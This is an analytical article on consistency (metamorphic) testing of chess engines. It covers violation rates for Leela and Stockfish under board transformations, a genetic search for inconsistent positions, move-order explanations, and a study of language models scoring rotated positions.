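| A recommended bishop move to f4 | The move had a winning chance of about 81% in a shallow search but dropped out of the top few moves with a bit more |
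| A board without pawns | A check by the rook, on g7 or b7 depending on the orientation, ranked first in the policy and scored highly within 125 nodes |

The first result is good evidence that Leela's error in that position was not permanent, although Leela needed about 30 times the default search budget to correct it. The second example also looks like an error that more search corrects.

More search can't explain the third result, because 125 nodes is less than the 400 that Fluri and colleagues used by default. The most likely reason is that the player had a different network, and the player was surprised that this made so much difference. Fluri and colleagues replied that a pair that fails on one version of Leela doesn't necessarily fail on another. Their early exploration suggested that other setups would give broadly similar results, but they had not run a proper experiment to confirm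 this.

Retesting published failures is biased, because these positions were chosen after one network contradicted itself on them. A different network or a larger search will almost always do better on them, even if it fails just as often on positions that weren't chosen this way. Finding out whether severe contradictions disappear at 12,000 nodes would require drawing a new sample and testing all of it with that many nodes.

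The rerun also doesn't change the original result at 400 nodes. Its practical lesson is only that someone who sees a suspicious score in one position can let the engine run a little longer before trusting it.

### Breeding boards with larger gaps

Severe contradictions are rare, so random sampling wastes most of its computing time. With 1,600 nodes, only about one random board in 2,000 had a gap above 0.5. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates from a group, recombines them and makes small random changes. The algorithm uses only the engine's scores, so it would work on any engine.

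The candidates were pawnless boards like those in the random sample. The algorithm's goal was to find boards that Leela scored very differently after a half turn. It worked as follows:

1. Create 1,000 random boards.
2. Evaluate each board and its half turn. The difference in evaluation is the board's fitness.
3. Select parents by tournament. In the usual form of this method, the program draws a random group of boards, here 10% of the population, keeps the fittest and repeats the draw until it has enough parents.
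4. Pair the parents at random and exchange some pieces between the two boards. This step is called crossover.
5. Change each board slightly at random, which is called mutation.
6. Return to step 2 with the new boards. After 20 generations, or earlier if a stopping rule applies, start again with 1,000 new random boards.

Crossover has to leave both players with equal material. For example, if each player has a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the program can exchange the two knights for the two bishops.

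For mutation, the program picks one of seven rules:

- reflect the board;
- rotate it;
- move a piece to any empty square;
- move a piece to an empty square next to it;
- play a legal move that captures nothing;
- change which player is to move;
- replace one type of piece with another for both players.

This can work only if similar boards tend to have similar gaps. If Leela's errors were scattered at random, a slightly altered copy of a bad board would be no more likely to fail than a new random board, and selection would not help. If the errors cluster, a slightly altered copy of a board with a gap of 0.3 may have a gap of 0.4, and the algorithm can move from the first to the second.

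The search stopped after 50,000 boards, the same number as in the random sample. A full run of 20 generations covers 20,000 boards, so unless many runs stopped early, each experiment had only two or three independent runs.

### Random and directed search at 1,600 nodes

Fluri and colleagues published the results of one directed search in June and three in October:

| Difference in evaluation | Random, June | Random, October | Directed, June | Directed, October |
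|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 3.7% | 15.0% | 9.3% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| Above 0.1 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Above 0.75 | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.08% to 0.2% |
| Above 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% to under 0.01% |

In the October figures, the three directed searches found many more large gaps than the random search. Each search covered 50,000 boards. The random search found about 25 boards with a gap above 0.5, while the directed searches found about 100, 250 and 150. For gaps above 0.75, the random search found about 5 boards, and the directed searches found about 45, 100 and 40. The second directed search also found at least one board with a gap above 1.0, while the random search found none.

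Yet the directed searches found fewer small gaps. About 9% of their boards had a gap above 0.05, compared with 15% of the random boards, and above 0.1 the rates were almost equal. This is odd, because an algorithm that favours large gaps should raise the whole distribution. In the June results, the directed search had the higher rate at every threshold up to 0.75.

### Why "up to 40 times" became "up to 9 times"

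In June, the authors wrote that the genetic algorithm found up to 40 times as many failures as random search, based on rates of 0.4% and 0.01% for gaps above 0.5. In October they wrote "up to 9×", which matches the first directed search at the 0.75 threshold, where the rates were 0.09% and 0.01%. The second directed search exceeded that figure, finding 10 times as many gaps above 0.5 as random search and 20 times as many above 0.75.

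The genetic algorithm's results in the October version are close to those in the June version at every threshold, but the random baseline rose by a factor of four to five at the four lowest thresholds.

The probable reason, as suggested earlier, is that the June baseline used only the half turn and the October baseline used all seven transformations. Changes to the engine's settings would also have affected the directed search, but its results hardly changed. The size of the increase also fits this explanation. If all seven transformations fail equally often, testing all of them instead of one can multiply the violation rate by at most seven. If each failed independently at a rate of 3.7%, the combined rate would be 23%. The actual rate of 15.0% is lower, as expected when failures overlap. For example, a wrong score for the original board can conflict with several of its transformations at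 once.

The code allows either baseline, because the program that luk-s published for transformations accepts any subset of the seven as a setting. Switching from one to seven would have taken a small change to a command. The repository includes a file with the exact commands for Leela, which may confirm which baseline was used.

If this explanation is right, the October comparison is unfair to the genetic algorithm, which searched for failures under only one transformation. That would also explain the missing small gaps. Compared with the June baseline, the October searches found about 2.3 times as many gaps above 0.05 and 20 to 50 times as many above 0.5.

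Another way to correct for this is to count searches instead of boards. A random board with seven transformations takes eight searches, and a board in the genetic algorithm takes two:

| Method | Engine searches | Gaps above 0.5 | Searches per gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, October | 400,000 | about 25 | 16,000 |
| Directed, first run | 100,000 | about 100 | 1,000 |
| Directed, second run | 100,000 | about 250 | 400 |
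| Directed, third run | 100,000 | about 150 | 670 |

By this measure, the directed search was 16 to 40 times as efficient. The upper end matches the June claim only by coincidence, and neither figure is precise. The June multiple of 40 depends on a random rate of 0.01%, or about 5 boards in 50,000. Given rounding alone, the actual count could have been anywhere from 3 to 7. The October multiple of 9 also depends on about 5 random boards.

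### Many failures or many copies of a few

Counting boards may still overstate how well the genetic algorithm does, because many of its boards are related, while random boards are almost all different. One board with a large gap can produce hundreds of descendants, many with the same error in a slightly different position.

Tournament selection quickly fills the population with close relatives. If each tournament draws 100 of the 1,000 boards and keeps the best, the fittest board wins one tournament in ten. The ten fittest boards, 1% of the population, together win about 65% of the tournaments and would supply that share of the next generation's parents. Crossover and mutation then alter the copies, but after a few generations most paired boards are so closely related that exchanging pieces between them changes little.

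Two of the mutations, rotation and reflection, only produce an equivalent board. One example is a rotation by 180 degrees. A board's fitness is the difference between Leela's scores for the board and for its 180-degree rotation, so both have the same fitness, and the program would count the same pair of scores twice. The eight orientations of a board form four such pairs, and Leela might score several of them inconsistently.

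The three October runs suggest that related boards did inflate the counts. Fluri and colleagues describe the algorithm as stable, which is true of the small gaps, whose rates ranged only from 8.5% to 8.9%. But the number of gaps above 0.5 varied from about 100 to about 250. If the finds were independent, a count of that size would typically vary by about 13 by chance. The wider spread is more consistent with failures that come in families of a few dozen boards, with some runs finding one more large family than others. Three runs are too few to estimate the size of the families, and differences in how long each run lasted could also have contributed to the spread.

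If the families are that large, 100 to 250 failures may reflect only a few separate weaknesses, while the 25 failures from random sampling probably reflect 25 different ones. The genetic algorithm would then be better for finding an extreme contradiction, and random sampling might be better for finding a variety of them. The description of the algorithm includes no step for removing duplicates or near-duplicates.

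Anyone could check this using the chess positions from the experiments, which are in the result files in the luk-s repository. They could rotate or reflect every failing board into one standard orientation, merge the boards that become identical, and then group boards that differ by the placement of a single piece. Counting the groups from each method would show how many distinct failures that method had found. A new search could also avoid the problem by lowering the fitness of boards that closely resemble earlier finds.

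The genetic algorithm searched only boards without pawns, so the largest contradictions it found are in positions that Leela would hardly ever meet. A search for errors that could decide games would have to stay closer to real play. It could start from positions in master games, use legal moves as the only mutations and measure fitness by the recommended-move gap. Every position it found could then arise in a game, like the position before Re8.

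## The same checks on Stockfish and on language models

All the contradictions so far came from one engine with one network. Fluri and colleagues also ran the four checks on Stockfish, which searches very differently, and other researchers ran similar tests on Stockfish and on language models. Each system gave different scores to equivalent boards, but the reasons apparently differed between systems.

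Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. It follows lines of play to a certain depth, assumes both players choose their best moves, and passes the score of the best line back to the original position. To save time, it abandons a move as soon as one good reply shows the move is worse than another it has already examined. Version 15.1, which the researchers tested, could score the positions at the ends of these lines with either a small neural network or an older hand-written formula that adds up material, king safety and other features.

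### Matching Stockfish's strength to Leela's

A node in Stockfish's search takes far less computation than one in Leela's, so Fluri and colleagues matched the engines by strength rather than by node count. They fixed Leela at 400 nodes and adjusted Stockfish's node count until each engine scored about half the points over at least 1,000 games. With its neural evaluation, Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes, or roughly 200 for each of Leela's. With its hand-written evaluation, it needed about 4.1 million, or more than 10,000 for each of Leela's. An even score over 1,000 games still allows a small difference in strength, about 20 rating points either way.

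Stockfish reports scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The same difference in centipawns can correspond to very different changes in the expected result, so the researchers used Stockfish's formula to convert each score into chances of a win, draw and loss, and calculated q from those.

The Stockfish experiments reused the positions from the Leela experiments. Searches of 4.1 million nodes took so much computation that the version with a hand-written evaluation was tested on only 200,000 positions per check. A later run of this version used only 81,000 nodes, on 100,000 positions for most checks and 50,000 for board transformations.

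| Check | Neural, 81,000 nodes: above 0.05 | Above 0.5 | Hand-written, 4.1 million nodes: above 0.05 | Above 0.5 | Hand-written, 81,000 nodes: above 0.05 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 25.6% | 1.1% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| Position mirroring | 25.0% | 0.9% | 16.4% | 0.2% | 25.8% | 1.0% |
| Forced moves | 11.1% | 0.8% | 15.6% | 0.4% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Board transformations | 7.5% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 25.9% | 6.9% |

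Mirroring was by far the easiest check for Leela, with a failure rate of 0.4% at the lowest threshold, but it was one of the hardest for Stockfish. With the neural evaluation, Stockfish's failure rates for mirrored positions and recommended moves were close at almost every threshold. Mirroring the board seems to change its score about as much as moving one ply further into the game.

Rotated and reflected boards had few small gaps but many large ones. About a quarter of their violations exceeded 0.5, compared with about 4% of the violations for mirrored positions. This may be because the boards were random. If one player is clearly winning, Stockfish may score every orientation as exactly 1, which leaves no gap, but if it finds the win in only some orientations, the gap is large.

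### Why Stockfish's rates don't show that it is less consistent than Leela

Leela's and Stockfish's scores both run from -1 to 1, but the scales differ. Leela gives a score of exactly 1 or -1 only when it has found a forced checkmate. Stockfish's formula gives a 100% chance of winning, which is a score of 1, whenever the advantage is large enough. Suppose both engines evaluate one board as a win and its mirror image as a draw. Leela might score the boards at 0.85 and 0, and Stockfish at 1 and 0. Stockfish's gap is larger even though both engines have made the same mistake.

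Fluri and colleagues conclude that this inflates Stockfish's differences and makes a direct comparison impossible. They also take the number of extreme gaps as evidence that Stockfish's conversion of scores into winning chances is poorly calibrated.

When a search finds a refutation, Stockfish's score for the move drops at once, while Leela's average falls gradually. If only one of two searches has found the refutation, their scores may therefore still be similar in Leela but would differ sharply in Stockfish. This would make Stockfish look less consistent even if both engines found refutations equally often.

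### More search or a better evaluation

Comparisons between the versions of Stockfish are safer. With its full budget, the hand-written version had fewer violations than the neural version in three of the four checks at the lowest threshold, and in all four above 0.5. This is surprising, because the hand-written formula evaluates positions less accurately. Either the formula was more robust to these checks, or the extra search compensated for its errors.

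The run with 81,000 nodes was meant to separate these explanations. (The paper gives the larger budget as 1.4 million nodes when it describes this test and as 4.1 million elsewhere, so one figure is probably a typo.) With equal budgets, the hand-written version lost its advantage. Its rates were about the same as the neural version's for mirrored positions and recommended moves, and much worse for the other two checks. Fluri and colleagues call this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation does.

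For mirrored positions, replacing Stockfish's evaluation formula with a neural network made almost no difference to the violation rate, while about 50 times as much search reduced it from 25.8% to 16.4%. For board transformations, both changes helped. The neural network alone reduced the rate from 25.9% to 7.5%, and the extra search alone reduced it to 3.7%. The network also more than halved the rate for forced moves.

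The test also shows that a stronger engine is not necessarily more consistent. The neural version wins a large majority of the games when both versions search 81,000 nodes, but its evaluations of mirrored positions were inconsistent about as often as the weaker version's.

### Stockfish at depth 10

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) separately tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They compared its score for each position with its scores for the left-to-right reflection, the colour-swapped mirror image and, if there were no pawns, the reflection across a diagonal. They also compared scores before and after the recommended move. In a fifth test, they replaced a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, and expected the score not to get worse. That rule has rare exceptions, because a queen can leave the opponent in stalemate where a rook would not.

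They found violations of every rule in Stockfish and showed that their tool could also test the engines Komodo, Houdini and Gull. They limited each Stockfish search by depth (10 plies) rather than by nodes.

A pair counted as a violation only if its scores differed by more than two limits, one absolute and one relative. For scores x and y, the relative difference is

|x - y| / (|x| + |y|).

Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns differ by 100, but their relative difference is 100 / 2,100, or about 0.05. Scores of 50 and 150 also differ by 100, but their relative difference is 100 / 200, or 0.5. The rule can therefore exclude the first gap, where both scores represent crushing advantages, and count the second.

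Two years later, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and got very similar results. For mirrored positions, 30.9% of pairs exceeded the strictest limits of 10 centipawns and 0.05, and 10.5% exceeded the loosest limits of 100 centipawns and 0.5. In that 10.5%, the scores were more than a pawn apart, and either one was more than three times the other or they favoured different players. Rerunning the test gave exactly the same results, so random variation in the engine wasn't the cause.

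But the replication team doubted that the results were good evidence of how Stockfish behaves as people use it. The dataset included random positions, endgames and checkmate problems, and a search depth of ten plies covers only five moves by each player. The team interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, who all considered depth 10 too shallow for any purpose. The players mentioned depths of 25 to 30 for serious analysis, and one said that Chess.com's built-in analysis used 18.

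### What happened at greater depth

Martin and colleagues expected deeper searches to reduce the violations. On the original dataset, they did not:

| Positions | Test | Change in violation rate from greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Position mirroring | up 6.9 points |
| Original dataset | Recommended move | up 5.9 points |
| Original dataset | Left-to-right reflection | down 1.9 points |
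| Original dataset | Diagonal reflection | down 1.6 points |
| Real games only | Position mirroring | down 7.7 points |
| Real games only | Recommended move | down 7.2 points |
| Real games only | Left-to-right reflection | down 6.9 points |

The figures are averages over all the limits. They come from searches to depths 15 and 20 for the original dataset and to depth 20 for real games.

Checkmates may explain why deeper searches made some results worse. In a checkmate problem or a lopsided random position, a search to depth 20 may find the mate on one board and just miss it on the other. A search to depth 10 would often miss it on both, so the scores would agree. Martin and colleagues report mates found on only one board at depth 20, but didn't test whether these caused the worse results.

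The original dataset contained only about 600 positions from real games, so the team added 21,000 from games on the chess site Lichess, played by people at every level. At depth 20, an average of 3.4% of these positions failed the left-to-right reflection test, and almost none had a gap of more than 30 centipawns. The players in the interviews thought a change of 30 to 50 centipawns could matter in a quiet position, so most of the gaps were too small to concern them. Changing to Stockfish 16 made little difference at depth 10 but further reduced the violations at depth 20.

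A position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games shows that the effect of depth can be irregular. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but on the mirrored board it gave the same player 2.17. With limits of 25 centipawns and 0.25, the two scores agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at 20, 22 and 24, and agreed from 25 to 30, the deepest search shown.

Martin and colleagues also searched 200 realistic positions without a depth limit, for up to 15 minutes. In every position, violations stopped beyond some depth, and they conclude that such a depth always exists. In one sense it must, because chess is finite and a complete search would give equivalent boards the same result. The experiment shows that violations often stop within a practical search, but they might return in a deeper one. In Carlsen's position, the eight depths up to 19 had no violations, but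 a greater depth did.

The sample is also too small to rule out rare failures, since finding none in 200 positions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Leela's most severe contradictions were much rarer than that, so a sample of 200 would almost certainly have contained none of them.

### How the order of moves changes a score

Méndez and colleagues had suspected that the order in which an engine examines moves was responsible. Chess programmers had given the same explanation years earlier on a forum, when tissatussa, in *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, asked why Stockfish changed its score after a colour swap. It works like this:

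1. Stockfish records the pieces as bits in a 64-bit number, with one bit for each square. To list the legal moves, it goes through the bits in a fixed order, so some squares always come before others.
2. Mirroring or reflecting the board moves the pieces to other squares. The same moves are still available, but they appear in a different order.
3. At the start of a search, Stockfish has no results to tell it which moves are promising, so the original order influences which ones it tries first.
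4. It searches early moves to the full depth and usually gives later ones a shallower search. A strong move may therefore get a full search on one board and a shallow one on the other.
5. The two searches find different things and return different scores. They also use their early results to choose the order of moves in the next, deeper round, so an initial difference can grow.

The fourth step is essential, because cutting off bad moves can't change the result of a plain alpha-beta search. Suppose White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black's best reply leaves White with 0.3. After B, one reply leaves White with 0.1 and another with -0.2. If the search starts with A, it drops B as soon as it reaches the reply worth 0.1, because B can't be worth more than that. If it starts with B, it examines both replies and then A. Either way it chooses A and returns 0.3, but starting with A takes less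 work.

Martin and colleagues attribute the effect partly to these cut-offs, but that explanation is incomplete. The order of the moves affects the score because Stockfish also takes riskier shortcuts. For example, if a quiet move wins a bishop several moves later, the search may go deep enough to find the win when the move is third in the list, but stop too early when it is twentieth.

The forum members also checked whether the evaluation itself caused the differences. They had Stockfish 8 score a position and its colour-swapped version using only the hand-written formula, without any search. Both scores were 0.70 pawns in favour of the player to move. Another member tried four equivalent boards, including left-to-right reflections, with a later development version, and all four scored 0.35. In these examples, the differences could only have come from the search.

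### Forcing the same order

To measure how much move order mattered, Martin and colleagues made two versions of Stockfish. The first sorted the legal moves by a fixed rule. The second translated each move back to the original board before sorting, so the pawn move c3 to c4 and its left-to-right reflection, f3 to f4, had the same place in both lists. The team then searched the original board with the first version and the transformed board with the second. They counted a difference as explained by move order only if it vanished completely.

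| Positions | Transformation | Differences explained at depth 10 | At depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Position mirroring | 95.4% | 10.0% |
| Random | Left-to-right reflection | 95.4% | 9.7% |
| Lichess, no castling rights | Position mirroring | 64.5% | 4.9% |
| Lichess, no castling rights | Left-to-right reflection | 67.8% | 5.4% |

Changing only the order of moves removed almost all of the differences for random positions at depth 10, which is close to proof that the order causes them there. The same change removed about two thirds of the differences for positions from real games.

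The evidence is much weaker at depth 20, partly because the scores had to match exactly and a deeper search gives a tiny mismatch more chances to affect the result. When the team accepted any remaining difference below 0.4 pawns, the order explained about half of the differences in both datasets. But that threshold is generous for real games, where most differences were already below it. The median for mirrored Lichess positions was 0.06 pawns.

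Something else must therefore distinguish the boards at greater depth. One candidate is the hash table, where Stockfish stores results for reuse. A mirrored position goes into a different slot from the original, so the two searches may overwrite different results. The team didn't test this.

The largest gaps at depth 20 all involved checkmate. In more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board but not on the other. Using the same order of moves reduced the gap to less than 0.4 pawns in about 45% of these random positions and 60% of the Lichess ones. About 2% of all random positions and 0.2% of all Lichess positions still had large gaps that the team couldn't explain. In many of these, one player seemed to be far ahead already, so missing the mate may have made little practical difference.

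### Are the differences faults?

Martin and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not a bug, but a feature" of how modern engines search. They add that a shallow search can produce "false violations". Fluri and colleagues treat every violation of an exact rule as a real error and say it shows that the engine can't be trusted to be right.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an error. Fluri and colleagues judge the score, while Martin and colleagues judge the code that produced it. In Carlsen's position, the two scores were 1.51 pawns apart, so at least one was wrong by about 0.75 pawns or more. That score is still wrong even though we know the order of moves caused the gap. But the code worked as its developers intended, searching some moves less deeply to save time.

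Martin and colleagues also have a practical reason for leaving the code alone, because making Stockfish treat equivalent boards in the same order would slow it down without improving its play. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish's developers test ideas by having volunteers' computers play games. A change that slows the engine and wins no extra games would probably fail such a test. Like a canonical input format for Leela, a fixed order would also hide many errors instead of correcting them.

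The term "false violations" is misleading, though. A violation is real even if a deeper search would remove it, and many people rely on scores from limited searches. Carlsen's position failed at depth 20, which is deeper than the setting one player reported for Chess.com. A warning that a score may be wrong helps people who read scores at that depth, even if a programmer has nothing to fix.

A fair criticism of Fluri and colleagues is that a violation after a fixed number of nodes doesn't show how long the error would persist with more search. A gap that disappears after another second of search matters less than one that persists for hours. Martin and colleagues are right that any such result should include the search depth or number of nodes, and that results from a single setting can be misleading.

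These checks have also found an ordinary programming error. In the same forum thread, a contributor working on Komodo described comparing the engine's evaluations, without any search, of each position and its flipped version. One term in the evaluation was supposed to detect a rook or queen attacking through a pawn. When both pieces stood behind the pawn, the code examined only the first one it found. On one board this was the queen, and the code counted the attack, but on the flipped board it was the rook, which was blocked by another piece, so the code counted nothing. The contributor fixed the error but noted that such corrections rarely add much playing strength.

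Testing the evaluation without the search removes the effect of move order, so it is better for finding faults in the code. Testing the final score shows what the user gets, but an inconsistency there may come from a code fault, the limited search, or both.

### How much of this applies to Leela

The move-order explanation for Stockfish doesn't directly apply to Leela, because Leela doesn't search moves early in its list more deeply than later ones. The order should matter only when two moves are tied, and mirroring probably doesn't change the order anyway. This is consistent with the two engines' different results on the mirroring check.

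Exact ties are probably too rare to cause violations in about a fifth of random boards. The changed network input is still a better explanation, so Leela's disagreements on rotated boards probably start in the network. Stockfish's disagreements on mirrored positions seem to start in the search.

A limited search can find a line on one board and miss it on an equivalent one, and this general point does carry over. More search reduced the violations in both engines, though only modestly for Leela's rotated boards.

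Running Leela's board transformation check with a single node and again with 400 would directly test whether the search usually reduces or amplifies the gap between evaluations, because any gap at a single node comes from the network. Fluri and colleagues used a single node only for recommended moves, and Martin and colleagues didn't test Leela.

### Six language models from 2025

Consistency checks can also find errors in systems that are much weaker at chess. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model received a position as a FEN and was asked to score it in centipawns from White's side. Stockfish could serve as a reasonable reference here, so the checks weren't the only way to find errors. The models' scores differed from Stockfish's by an average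 of 3.3 to 7.4 pawns.

The hardest test was rotating a board without pawns by 180 degrees. Hu and colleagues called a pair consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns. This is a looser standard than any in the engine studies, since going from a level position to a three-pawn advantage would change Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5. Even so, the best model was consistent on only 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the worst on 1.6%.

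The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, but in 352 of them the scores were more than 300 centipawns apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat answered for both boards in most pairs, but often claimed a forced mate on at least one, although Stockfish had found none. Kimi K2 Turbo and Grok 4.1 Fast usually left at least one board without a score.

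Many of these failures seem to come from misreading the position. A FEN lists the pieces row by row, starting from Black's side. The earlier example with a white king on b3, a white rook on h8 and a black king on b1 begins

7R/8/8/8/8/1K6/8/1k6

where capital letters are White's pieces and numbers count empty squares. A half turn reverses the whole string:

6k1/8/6K1/8/8/8/8/R7

In published games, Black's pieces tend to appear near the start of the string and White's near the end. Rotating the board by a half turn often reverses this order. The six models explicitly refused 1,367 of the 3,000 requests to score a rotated board, compared with 355 for the same boards before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 refusals, the model described the position as illegal or impossible. In 818, it said that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour.

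Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned FENs in their usual form and depend on familiar text patterns. The false reports of extra kings support this, but the researchers couldn't inspect the models to test it. If they are right, the cause differs from anything in Leela or Stockfish, which both receive the right pieces on the right squares.

The models did better on colour swaps, left-to-right reflections and descriptions of the same position in words. Among pairs with two ordinary scores, Hu and colleagues found that between 13.0% and 40.9%, depending on the model, were more than 300 centipawns apart. A left-to-right reflection reverses each row of the FEN but leaves the rows in place, so the text stays closer to its usual form.

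In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the original position had castling rights that the rotated one had lost, so the two weren't exactly equivalent. The researchers limited this problem by keeping only pairs whose two positions Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other. Lost castling rights also can't explain all of GPT-5.1's 352 inconsistent pairs, because at least 129 of them must have come from positions without castling rights. But the filter removed the pairs on which Stockfish was least consistent, so we can't tell from these results how much more consistent Stockfish would have been than the language models without it.

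Five of the six models answered without first reasoning through the position. The researchers considered a reasoning version of Grok, but in a preliminary test it used more than 33,000 tokens (pieces of text) on reasoning before giving a short answer. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned by default, and it failed on rotated boards too. This result is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because 144 of Gemini's requests ran out of tokens before producing an answer. A better test would run the same model with and without reasoning. The researchers also requested each score only once, so they can't separate the effect of a transformation from ordinary variation between answers.

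### No repeat on newer Leela networks

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published results of the four checks on a later Leela network, so the published violation rates for Leela all come from network 807785, which has an older design. Martin and colleagues suggested applying such checks to chess programs based on transformers, which Leela's newer networks use.
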